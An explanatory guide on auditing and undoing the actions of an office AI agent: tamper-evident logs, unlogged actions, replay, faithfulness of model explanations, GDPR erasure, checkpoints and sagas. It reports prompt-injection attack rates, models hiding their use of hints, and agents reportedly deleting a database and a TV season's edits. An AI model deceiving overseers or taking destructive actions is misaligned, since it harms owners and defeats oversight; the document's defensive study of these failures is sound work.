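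| Customers start sending a new kind of request | Error rates from earlier mail | Test on a new sample |
| The agent fails, or nearly does | The claim that this contradicts | Find the cause and revise the argument |

Critics object that a safety case can make weak evidence look strong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that most arguments for very high reliability combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. By their calculation, a long test without failures and a developer's good record together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. According to the guidelines for aircraft software they described, no available method could establish the required failure rates with enough confidence, so the guidelines relied on good practice and documentation instead. Rabanser and colleagues have a similar worry about their own measures,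 which a firm could use to justify deploying an agent too early.

A written safety case gives a critic specific claims to challenge, which a folder of test results does not. This helps only if the reader is willing to find fault with it. In a firm of twelve people, the owner who writes the safety case also wants the agent to start work, so an outsider or a sceptical employee should review the safety case. The reviewer should ask for the number behind each claim, such as "fewer than 3 in 1,000 emails misfiled, from a random sample in March". The owner would have no such number for the agent's advice about cracked kettles, because nobody has tested it.

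## Logs: what a record can prove

The firm wants to show what happened, and why, for every refund, email and database change. To do this, the owner needs a log, which the harness writes while the agent works. Tests measure what the agent usually does, so they cannot show what it did in the particular case a complaint is about.

Suppose the bookkeeper discovers in October that the agent refunded $180 on order 6034 in August, although the customer never complained. By then the agent has rewritten much of its memory, the provider may have replaced the model, and no employee remembers what happened that day.

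### What each entry should hold

| Field | Entry for the August refund | What nobody can find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the model | Instructions, note 88 and the list of open complaints | Whether an outsider's email told the agent to pay |
| Stored items in that input | Note 88, "6034: kettle broken", from an email about order 6043 | Where the wrong number came from, and what else relied on the note |
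| Proposed call | Refund $180 on order 6034 | Whether the model or the refund tool chose the amount |
| Permission | Standing limit of $200 per order, no approval by a person | Whether an employee agreed to the payment |
| Result | Accepted by the payment service, confirmation 7714 | Whether the money went out once, twice or not at all |
| Versions | Model, harness, instruction files and refund tool | Whether the firm has since replaced the part that failed |

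With all six fields and a time for each entry, the bookkeeper can see that the agent probably swapped two digits when it wrote the note. But the harness can record only which notes the model received, not which of them affected its choice.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list of eight fields. The fields record the proposed action separately from the command that ran, because the software between the two can introduce errors. They also record which agent delegated a task to which.

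To measure how much such fields help, Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and tried to trace each fault to the step where it began. They found the right step in 98.3% of the runs using their full log, and in 16.7% using a log of tool calls alone. When they removed the links between stored items and their sources from the full log, its rate fell to 48.3%. They designed the log with these kinds of fault in mind, so faults in a real office would probably be harder to trace.

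More entries also cannot make up for a missing field. If a log doesn't record who approved each refund, an operator cannot use it to determine whether the large refunds were approved, however many entries it has. Sometimes the field is empty because the agent never asks for approval. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in only 6 of 483 recorded attacks in STAC, but in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything.

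### Building a tamper-evident log

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can delete a line from it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect the deletion, but does not prevent it. It relies on a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and it is not practical to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

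The harness starts from a fixed value *h*(0). When it writes the first entry, *e*(1), it computes *h*(1) = *H*(*h*(0), *e*(1)) and stores the result next to the entry. It does the same for each later entry:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. If someone changes the August refund from $180 to $80, the hash stored with that entry no longer matches. If they replace that hash too, the next one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

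A forger with access to the whole file can recompute all the later hashes almost instantly. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that people can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the log with a hash kept elsewhere. The firm could email the latest hash to its accountant every evening. The accountant learns nothing about customers from it, and the forger cannot produce a different history that ends in the same hash.

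| Alteration | Hashes alone | With a hash sent out every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Change an old entry and leave the hashes | Exposed | Exposed |
| Change an old entry and recompute the later hashes | Hidden | Exposed |
| Delete the newest entries | Hidden | Exposed if the accountant already has a later hash |
| Show two people different versions | Hidden | Exposed |
| Rewrite today's entries before the evening | Hidden | Hidden |
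| Leave an action out from the start | Hidden | Hidden |
| Write a false entry from the start | Hidden | Hidden |

Bindschaedler and colleagues made such alterations to a log of 10,000 simulated events. The hashes alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested, missing only those at the last entry, and never exposed a second version of the log. With all its layers, including hashes published on a blockchain, their system detected every alteration they tried. It took about 48 millionths of a second per entry, and they estimated that publishing the hashes would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap blockchain. By their analysis, a blockchain is worth using when the two sides of a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party in advance, but a firm and its accountant don't need the blockchain.

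The firm may also have to prove to a customer that a single entry is in the log without showing the rest. With a simple chain, the verifier has to work through the log from the start. *Right to History* (2026) instead uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then combines those pairs in pairs, until one hash is left. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries.

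### Actions the log leaves out

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the entries since the accountant received the last hash, but the harness may still have left actions out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no check of the log alone can rule this out. Suppose that in one case, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval, and the harness does not record it. The two logs are identical, with valid hashes and signatures throughout. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can never safely conclude that every email had approval.

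Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The office agent should therefore have its own mail account.

Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One email with no recorded approval disproves "a person approves every email", provided the list of approvals is complete, while supporting the claim requires the firm to account for every email. Zhao and colleagues also insist that a component the agent does not control should record the approvals, because a click logged by the agent's own chat window is no stronger evidence than the agent's own report.

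In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues made a harness write false records on purpose. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

Records can have gaps without any bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records contained no sign of them.

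Careful reading missed more than half of the altered records. The best language model in the study flagged 49% of them, along with 5% of the untouched records. A panel of people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. A second record, kept outside the harness, captured everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

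The firm already has second records of this kind for its most important side effects. A nightly script could compare the agent's log with the payment account and the mail service's sent folder. If a refund appears only in the payment account, the harness failed to record it, and if it appears only in the log, the log entry is false. No second record can confirm the reason for a refund, such as a broken kettle. The agent must not be able to delete sent mail, or it could remove both records. Database changes need a log kept by the database itself.

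### Logging the intention first

If the harness crashes after paying a refund but before recording it, the log has no record of the payment. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by logging each action before carrying it out. The system, developed at Meta, divides an agent into parts that communicate through a shared log. A driver calls the model and logs the proposed action as an intention. Voters, which can be fixed rules or other models, log their votes. A decider counts the votes and logs "commit" or "abort". If the decision is to commit, an executor carries out the action and logs the result. At most one intention is open at a time, so after a crash the firm has only one action to look up in the payment account.

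This depends on isolating the executor, which runs code that a model wrote. It therefore works in a sandbox with no access to the other parts, and it can add results to the log but not votes. The basic guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes the systems the agent works on. That assumption fails at the firm, where employees issue refunds too. In that case, Balakrishnan and colleagues promise only that the agent's own actions will not turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

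The voters will sometimes approve a harmful action. If the action damages only outside systems, the log remains accurate. If it alters the executor, the executor can then report false results, and the log no longer matches what happened. The worst case is an action that replaces the voters or the decider, because the system then approves everything. Running these parts on separate infrastructure under separate identities is meant to prevent this. In the tests, however, the voters and the decider were only separate processes, and the driver was not separated from the executor.

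On the AgentDojo benchmark, a rule-based voter cut the success rate of attacks on an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a model that could overrule the first, raised that share to 78.4%. A language model had derived the rules from runs on the same benchmark, so new attacks would probably succeed more often.

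### The cost of logging, and of doing without

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it keeps evidence of this quality, and that most systems do not. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of which involved a tool accepting unchecked input from the model. These findings are weaknesses in code, not missing log entries, so they are indirect evidence about logs, but they suggest that the data such systems record may be unreliable.

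The delay that logging adds is a poor reason not to log. In the same paper, a program that checked every tool call and wrote a signed, hash-chained entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model call takes one to thirty seconds.

Investigators can recover very little without a log. One method hides a statistical pattern in the text that each agent in a team writes, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a test with every agent's name removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, while other methods reached 4% at most. The method would not recover a missing record of a refund or approval. Nian and colleagues developed all three tools and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

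### Replaying the August session

With a good log, the firm can replay the August session, using the recorded outputs in place of the model and the tools. It can also rerun the model on the same input, but the model may produce a different action.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) combines the two. The firm could feed the recorded call, "refund $180 on order 6034", into a new refund function that first looks for a complaint, and check that the function now blocks the payment. In six small recorded incidents, such tests failed with the faulty code and passed with the corrected code every time. The models were simulated, so the result confirms that playback works, but not that it works with real agents. Playback is also unreliable when a tool depends on something missing from the log, such as the time or the state of a database.

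Replaying a run exactly requires care even when no model is called. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in a simulated set of apps. Only 42 reruns matched the original under the declared settings, but 68 matched when they also reset the random-number generator before each step. In four cases the outputs matched but the stored data did not, so comparing outputs alone is not enough.

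Rerunning the model adds more variation. A model usually draws each token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. Operators can often turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives two reasons why hosted models still vary. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. The order of the additions depends on how many requests the provider processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeated its output exactly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says that a seed doesn't guarantee this with a remote service.

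A single rerun in October therefore cannot show what the agent did in August. If the provider still offers the same model, the operator can run it on the same input a hundred times in a test environment to estimate how often it makes this refund.

### The agent's own explanation

The owner could also ask the agent why it made the refund. It might reply that the customer had reported a broken kettle, but it composes this answer afterwards from the text available to it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that such text can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In an experiment described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), researchers put hints into questions, and models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases.

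Changing the input is a better way to find a cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked a model to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it misstated the range in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. The firm could run the August input 30 times with note 88 and 30 times without it. If the refunds stop when the note is removed, the note was a cause, whatever explanation the agent gives.

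Stated reasons still have some value. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites work in which models' explanations helped predict their behaviour. If a model writes "skip the check, the customer is angry", the owner has something to investigate, but the absence of such a sentence proves nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. An owner who logs reasoning should label it as the model's statement.

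### Permanent logs and deleted customers

Harbour Café closes its account and asks the firm to erase its data. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", and the log contains a lot of personal data because it is full of customers' emails. But if the firm deletes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. The survey *Always-On Agents* describes this conflict between deletion and permanent records.

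The usual compromise keeps personal data out of the chain. Each log entry holds the time, the type of action, the decision and a hash of the content. The content is stored elsewhere, encrypted with a key used only for that customer's data. To erase the data, the firm destroys the key. The content becomes unreadable, even in old backups that the firm cannot edit, but the hashes in the log still match. The firm must also destroy any master key from which it could recompute the customer's key.

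A reader of the log can still see that the agent emailed customer 88 on 3 July. They can also easily recover something short, such as a phone number, from a plain hash by hashing every possible number until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without a secret key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction and what the remaining data reveals. The firm also loses evidence by destroying keys, because it can no longer read its own July quote if the café later disputes the price.

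Copies in the agent's memory are harder to erase than the original message. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) considers a strict rule that deletes every note written while the erased message was in the model's input. The harness can apply this rule only if it has logged those inputs. If the model read *f* messages to write a note, and customers have a fraction *p* of all messages erased, the note survives with probability about (1 − *p*)^*f*. With 1% of messages erased, a note based on 4 messages survives 96% of the time, but a summary of 300 survives only 5%. The paper therefore recommends writing notes from a few messages at a time.

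The simplest protection is to log less data and delete it sooner. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that logging personal data is itself processing under the GDPR, and recommends an expiry date for old logs. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation whose logs held too much information about erasure requests. But an operator cannot delete everything immediately, because it needs the records for disputes and the law may require it to keep some of them.

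### Reading the log in time

The August refund was in the log for two months before anyone looked. Nian and colleagues call the time between a violation and its discovery "audit detection latency", and a system can meet their definition of auditable even if discovery takes months.

Software can read a log as the harness writes it, but it may still have little time to act. Kekatos and colleagues replayed successful AgentDojo attacks, and their rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in the rest. When the alarm came early, the median lead was one tool call. A person alerted by email will usually open the message after the damage is done, so the alarm has to pause the agent automatically.

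No alarm would have stopped the August refund, which was below the limit and matched the payment account. Someone had to compare it with the customer's emails to find the mistake. If the agent makes one such mistake a week and an employee checks a random fifth of all refunds, the firm will take about five weeks on average to catch one. If the employee instead checks every refund above $150 the next morning, the firm will find a $180 mistake within a day, but a $120 mistake could go unnoticed indefinitely.

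## Rollback: what can be undone

With a good log, the bookkeeper can trace the August refund to two swapped digits, but the $180 is still in the customer's account. The owner also wants to promise that the firm can undo any mistake the agent made. How much the firm can undo depends mostly on the kind of action the agent took.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides what an operator may need to restore into epistemic state and world state. Epistemic state is what the agent has in its context, including its observations and beliefs. Because this is only data, the harness can always cut it back to an earlier point. World state covers the changes the agent has made outside itself, some of which cannot be undone.

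The owner of a persistent agent can undo changes to its memory file by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, every night and loading it when something goes wrong. Loading a checkpoint would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Loading a checkpoint also doesn't recall emails already sent to customers or reverse payments.

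### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. In the office, each class has some actions that clearly fit and some that are doubtful.

| Class | How to undo the action | Example | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | Looking up an order | Opening an email marks it as read, so an employee may overlook it |
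| Exactly reversible | A second action puts everything back | Changing a price in the database after saving the old one | A salesperson has already quoted the new price |
| Compensable | A second action leaves an acceptable result | Booking a courier who charges a fee for cancelling | The firm withdraws an offer after the customer has turned down another supplier |
| Irreversible | No later action is good enough | Deleting the only copy of a file | PocketOS's database seemed lost until its hosting provider recovered it |

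The paper calls the first class "idempotent". Programmers usually also apply that word to actions such as setting a price to $60, which changes something the first time but has no further effect when repeated.

According to Zhai and colleagues, when an action turns out to conflict with what the user wants, the user loses nothing by undoing it in the first class and usually little in the second. In the third class some loss is unavoidable, and in the fourth the user cannot get everything they want. A better model does not reduce these losses, because they depend on the action and not on the planner. The proof does little more than restate the definitions, but it implies that the owner can reduce the losses only by changing the tools, for example by choosing a mail service that can recall a message before delivery.

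The paper also works out how far back to go. If going back further always takes more work, the point that takes the least work is just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's wishes. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, simulated users changed their minds partway through a task. Going back to this point gave results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools in these tests were already labeled by class, which is rare for real tools.

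In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 (57%) in the class that is hardest to undo.

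These labels are rough. One of the paper's authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and kept 75 unchanged but moved 67 to a class that is harder to undo. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Both vary by firm, so the owner should classify the office agent's tools for this firm.

### Disclosure

Suppose the agent emails one customer's home address to another. Even if the mail service can delete the message, the recipient may have already read it. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi put any content delivered to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete it.

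How far a firm can undo the effects of a sent email depends on what the email contained. If it quoted a wrong price, a correction works reasonably well, because the customer then knows the right one. A correction doesn't help if the email disclosed a customer's home address, because the address was accurate. The firm can only limit the consequences by asking the recipient to delete the message and warning the customer. A leaked password is easier to deal with because the firm can change it.

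Reading can also disclose data, because a web address can contain a customer's details. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless list fetching a web page as an action without effect. To address this risk, Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that asks for approval before a web request if the agent has read data in the same session and the site is not on an approved list. They replayed recorded attacks and could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. The rule asked for approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that asks only before actions that change something. The new rule added nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs, but both rules asked about 1.6 times per run, which is a lot for an employee with forty emails a day.

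### Sagas

Databases can treat several changes as one, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This usually requires locking the data until the last change is complete, which is impractical for a job that runs for days or involves several companies. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies it to language-model agents.

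A saga splits a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. Each step *T*ᵢ takes effect on its own and has a compensation *C*ᵢ that offsets it. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ down to *C*₁.

In Chang and Geng's example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the agent cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, and pays any fees. The full sequence is then *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁. The agent cancels in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

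To cancel a booking, the agent needs the confirmation number, cancellation deadline and cancellation fee, so SagaLLM saves these when it makes the booking. It also records which steps depend on which, so that it can cancel only the part of the trip that a failure affects.

The drawback of working without locks is that other people see the job half finished. While the agent held the Berlin room, the hotel may have turned another guest away, and cancelling the booking will not bring that guest back.

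### Forty records, twelve emails and three refunds

On a Monday morning the sales manager tells the office agent that the travel kettle now costs $45. The agent saves the note "kettle: $45", although the ordinary kettle still costs $60. By Wednesday noon, when the manager notices the mistake, the agent has changed the price in 40 customer records with open quotes, emailed 12 of those customers about the lower price, and refunded $15 each to three customers who had recently paid $60.

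The firm could repair the damage in this order:

1. Pause the agent's emails, refunds and scheduled jobs, so that nobody else hears of the $45 price.
2. Quarantine the note and everything the agent derived from it, or the agent will make the same changes again when it resumes.
3. Use the log to list every action from a session that had the note in its input.
4. Send the 12 customers the correct price, because any of them could order at any moment.
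5. Put the old price back in the 40 records.
6. Decide what to do about the three refunds.
7. Restart the agent and check its next few quotes.

None of these repairs depends on another, so the owner can start with the most urgent one, whereas a strict saga would start with the latest group of actions. The correction emails must take the price from the manager's list, because the records will still show $45 when the emails go out.

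Suppose an agent changed the price in 40 records and the operator wants to undo the changes. The database keeps the old values, so software can directly restore the 33 records that nobody has edited since. In five others, an employee later corrected a phone number or an address. Restoring the whole record would erase that correction, so the software should restore only the price. In the last two, an employee has already changed the price again, so a person has to review them.

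Waghmare and Sufi tested the same problem with text files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later work. A merge restored the text and kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to settle. They also tested a small database, where removing a table the agent had created could also delete a row that somebody had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the loss.

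After the repair, 12 customers have received two contradictory emails and the firm has lost $45. The firm cannot reverse the refunds through the payment service. The owner could ask the three customers to return $15 each, but the loss of goodwill would probably outweigh the money recovered.

Customers who have already acted on the price are a bigger problem. If a hotel ordered 30 kettles at $45 on Tuesday, honouring the price costs the firm $450. Refusing may lose the customer, and a court might hold the firm to its offer anyway. If a shop has printed the price in its catalogue, the firm can't correct every copy. No compensation written in advance covers such cases, so the owner has to negotiate.

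The repair can also fail partway through. If the mail program crashes after sending seven corrections, someone has to know which customers received them, or some will get a third email. Logging each correction before and after sending it leaves only one message in doubt.

### How restoring a checkpoint can make things worse

Loading Sunday night's checkpoint instead would remove the wrong note, but it would also erase the agent's memory of the legitimate refunds it made on Monday and Tuesday. If those requests were still in the mailbox, the agent could pay them again.

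Ordinary software guards against repeated payments with a reference number. If a program crashes and sends the same request again, the payment service recognizes the number and does not pay twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only if the second request carries the same number. A restored agent's model writes the request again and may generate a new number, so the service treats it as a new payment. In a test with a simulated bank, the agent crashed after a transfer and the harness restored it to an earlier point, before the transfer. The payment went out twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

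Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used permission. Suppose an employee approves one large refund, the agent makes it, and the owner then restores a checkpoint from just after the approval. The agent again holds the approval but has no record of using it. In the same study, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted the used approval both times. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

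Changing when checkpoints are saved does not reliably solve this. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested saving before and after the action on 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed outside resources, with a failure between the two steps. When the agent acted first, 90 workflows went wrong because the restored agent had no record of the action and repeated it. When it saved first, 93 went wrong because the checkpoint recorded an action that had not happened.

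Checkpoints also leave things out. Some systems save only the conversation and the agent's progress, some save the files it works on, and others save the whole virtual machine. Wu and colleagues restored one random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs on five such systems. In 67% of runs, the checkpoint lacked some internal state that mattered to the task. For example, a restored agent's history might show that it had tested a file when the file had gone back to an untested version. Saving the whole machine avoided this problem but could not restore anything outside the machine. Unrecorded outside effects appeared in only 2.3% of runs, mainly because few of the test tasks used outside services, which an office agent uses all day.

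The wording of saved state can also be misread after a restore. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning may change. A note about "today's price" should therefore give the date.

### Remembering what the checkpoint forgets

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. Restoring the agent does not change this log. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the logged ones, ignoring details such as a new reference number or time.

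If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the program returns the recorded answer without repeating the action. If the recipient or amount differs, it blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier entry, and requires the agent to declare that it is starting a new branch of work. If the call would reuse a spent permission, the program warns the agent beforehand.

The researchers tested the failures but have not built this remedy, and they note that the second model could misjudge a call. If a customer reports two broken kettles from one order, the second $60 refund looks like a repeat of the first. A simpler option for a small firm is to have the harness create the reference number from the complaint, such as "complaint 88, item 2". The model then cannot change it, and the payment service can reject duplicates by itself.

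*ACRFence* examined 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. The later *Resume Means Resume* (2026) comes closer to a usable repair. It uses a machine-checked model to specify how agents should resume, measures five frameworks against that specification, and supplies a fix for the software layer that stores checkpoints.

### Three systems and what they restore

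*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems and can undo its own repairs. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. Both differ from SagaLLM in what they restore and in the assumptions they rely on.

| System | What it restores | What it assumes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
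| SagaLLM | Outside steps such as bookings, through compensations | Each step has a compensation that works | More consistent plans on four planning problems |
| STRATUS | Settings and resources of a cloud system | One agent makes changes at a time, and every undo is exact | At least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents |
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and the files in its workspace | The damage is within the workspace, and an outside check reports failures | Tasks completed rise from 62.2% to 87.8% |

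SagaLLM's tests provide the least evidence about undoing real damage, because they concern schedules. In one test, Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, had to replan a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Its new plan left the oven unattended, although the instructions forbade this. SagaLLM keeps such constraints outside the main model and has small separate agents check them. This is useful, but the tests do not measure how often a hotel, for example, will accept a cancellation.

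STRATUS scores a fault's severity as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. Before a repair, it records the system's state. It then runs at most 20 commands and computes the score again. If the score has risen, it undoes the commands in reverse order. By induction, no repair leaves the system worse than it was when the agents started.

The guarantee covers only the state between repairs. In one of the paper's examples, the score rises from 15 to 30 during a failed repair before the undo returns it to 15. Customers of the cloud service would notice the difference until then. Chen and colleagues also concede that exact undo is hard when a change involves outside systems. To get this guarantee for the office agent, the owner would first need a score that rises when a kettle has the wrong price.

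AgentRewind provides the clearest evidence that an agent's context and files have to be restored together. Zhuang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. When a check fails, the agent can choose an earlier checkpoint to return to, and it keeps a short summary of what went wrong. Without that summary, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%. When the harness restored the agent's context but not the files, so that the two no longer matched, the rate was 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for agents that never went back.

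The gain was smaller on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it could restore the office agent's memory file and drafts but could not recall emails the agent had sent.

### Rolling back memory

In their survey, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability". The simplest form is to load an old copy of the whole memory, which works well if somebody notices the error quickly. But nobody noticed the digits swapped in August until October. If the agent writes 15 notes a day, going back 60 days would discard about 900 later notes, including customers' new addresses.

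Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring back things the firm removed on purpose, such as the data of a customer who asked for erasure in September or a permission the manager has since withdrawn. The firm has to keep a list of erasures and withdrawals outside the checkpoint and apply it after every restore.

The alternative is to remove only the bad note and what came from it. Suppose the harness records which stored items were in the model's input whenever the agent wrote a new one. An employee or a short program can then list every item written while the bad note was in the input, and repeat the search for each item found until nothing new appears. The final list includes summaries, procedures and search-index entries, as well as any emails and refunds from the same sessions.

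This list will usually be too long, because many notes in the input had no influence on the result. If each session loads 20 notes and writes three, the search may soon cover most of the memory. The firm can narrow the search by first checking items that mention kettles or prices, but it might miss a summary that says only "discounts apply to most products".

Deleting a summary of 50 messages because one was wrong would also delete the information from the other 49. The harness should instead call the model again to summarize those 49, though the new summary may omit something the old one contained. If the firm has already deleted the original messages, the harness cannot rebuild the summary.

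Ding and colleagues propose a test that scores whether a memory system can recover from bad state, whereas most benchmarks score only its answers. In a pilot, they found that current memory software does not expose some of the information such a test needs. A simpler check for an owner choosing a memory system is whether it can list everything derived from a given note.

### Delaying actions that are hard to undo

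The firm can avoid some of these problems by delaying when an action becomes final. With staging, the agent writes its changes to a separate copy, and software or a person later moves them to the live database. With soft deletion, the agent marks a record as deleted and the database keeps it for a while. STRATUS similarly moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. An outgoing queue holds each email for a set time, during which anyone in the office can cancel it.

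A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. If people notice mistakes at a steady rate, after *T* hours on average, they will catch a share of 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*) during a delay of *d* hours. If *T* is 8 hours, they will catch about 12% of mistakes with a one-hour delay and about 95% with a one-day delay. Few customers would accept a day's wait for every reply, but the owner could hold emails that announce a new price until a person has read them.

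The number of actions can also trigger a delay. A rule that delays any series of more than ten similar record changes would have stopped the kettle price change after ten records instead of 40. Soft deletion needs a time limit, because the firm must eventually erase a customer's data if the customer asks.

A stricter approach is to refuse whatever the agent cannot undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a program that looks for a way to reverse each proposed change and blocks the change if it finds none that is good enough. They tested six models on customer-service tasks in three industries. The average score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.35 to 0.46, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The score measures completed tasks, so it does not show how much harm the program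 prevented. Most of an office agent's job is answering mail, which cannot be undone once sent, so an agent limited to reversible actions could do little of that job.

### Backups beyond the agent's reach

In October 2026, the Swedish reality series *The Challenge Sverige* lost the finished edits of its second season, a few weeks before the season's premiere on 22 November. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the edits beyond recovery.

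The broadcaster, TV4, instead blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), and moved the premiere to 2027 so that the whole season could be re-edited. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed from the first day, and *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports TV4's denial. The AI claim rests on unnamed sources, and TV4 has a reputation to protect, so their accounts are not enough to settle who deleted the files. But by TV4's own account, a working backup would have saved the season.

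The kitchen-equipment firm needs backups that the agent cannot change. If the backups are in the same account as the live data, one command can delete both, as apparently happened at PocketOS. The backup service should use a separate login that is never stored on the agent's machine, and should refuse to delete or overwrite a copy before a fixed date. A nightly copy limits the loss to one day's changes. The firm should keep some copies for much longer than a month, because it took two months to notice the August refund.

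A backup that nobody has ever restored may be empty or incomplete. To check, an employee could load the latest copy on a spare machine once a month and look up a few recent orders. Copies that the harness makes before a risky change also need checking. Waghmare and Sufi's system requires confirmation that the copy exists before the agent may act, and it treats the change as irreversible if copying fails.

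### Should the agent repair its own damage?

An agent can often start repairs sooner than an employee, and it has the details of what it did in its context. There is also some evidence that agents can recover by themselves. Zhuang and colleagues gave an agent another chance in 50 runs where it was stuck. It completed 8% of the tasks when it could only continue, and 30% when it could also go back to a checkpoint of its choice. Even with checkpoints and outside feedback on what was wrong, it still failed at most of the tasks.

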